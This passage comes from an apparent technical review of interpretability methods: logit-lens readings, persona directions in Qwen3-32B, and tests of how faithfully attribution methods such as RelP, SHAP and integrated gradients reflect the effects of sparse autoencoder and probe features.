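Multiplying $J_l$ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction per vocabulary token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the dot products of a hidden vector with these directions determine how the tokens rank, because the final normalisation divides every token's score by the same number. Zahedi and colleagues swapped directions of this kind to replace "Texas" with "California".

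When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word was in the prompt or the answer. According to *U-Space* (2026), a lens computed from only ten prompts already did better than established alternatives.

The lens has directions only for single tokens. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, although *U-Space* notes that R-Lens, a variant with a modified backward pass, reads early layers more clearly. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word.

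Researchers can also apply the lens to a direction found by other means. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a direction in Qwen3-32B that separates its normal behaviour as an assistant from role-play, once for each of 31 languages. When they approximated each direction with a few lens directions, the first word chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. They take this as a sign that most of the directions still represent an assistant. "Recommendations" fits that reading but "subsidies" hardly does, so the words are better treated as clues to what each direction represents.

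### Scores for learned features

Attribution methods can also score the features of a sparse autoencoder. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to select features in Pythia-70M that help the model match verbs with their subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. The circuits RelP selected preserved the behaviour about as well as those chosen by integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP used much less computation.

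An October 2026 test of individual features was less encouraging. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of GPT-2 small. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

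The scores predicted the size of these effects only modestly, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients. They did not predict the direction of the effects, as every correlation was slightly negative and none was statistically significant. The methods' scores correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80 for the more complex probe.

Averaging may explain part of the failure to predict direction. Suppose a feature has a probe weight of 2 and an activation of 0 in half the reviews and 1 in the other half. Relative to its average activation of 0.5, it scores −1 in the first half and +1 in the second. Its average score is zero, even though activating it always pushes the probe towards "positive". The weights of the simple linear probe, which don't have this problem, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41. Scores for individual reviews also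 predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but the correlations were still only about 0.1.

Another limitation of the test is that its scores explain the probe's prediction, while its interventions measure GPT-2's own preference between two words. A feature can help a probe recognise sentiment without having much effect on what GPT-2 writes next. The result is therefore evidence against using a probe's attributions to predict how a model will behave, but weaker evidence against attribution patching, which differentiates the model's own output.

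Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features should matter. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the scores separated the features that changed from the others fairly well, at 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the result was 0.52, so the methods were almost no better than chance at detecting features that had disappeared.
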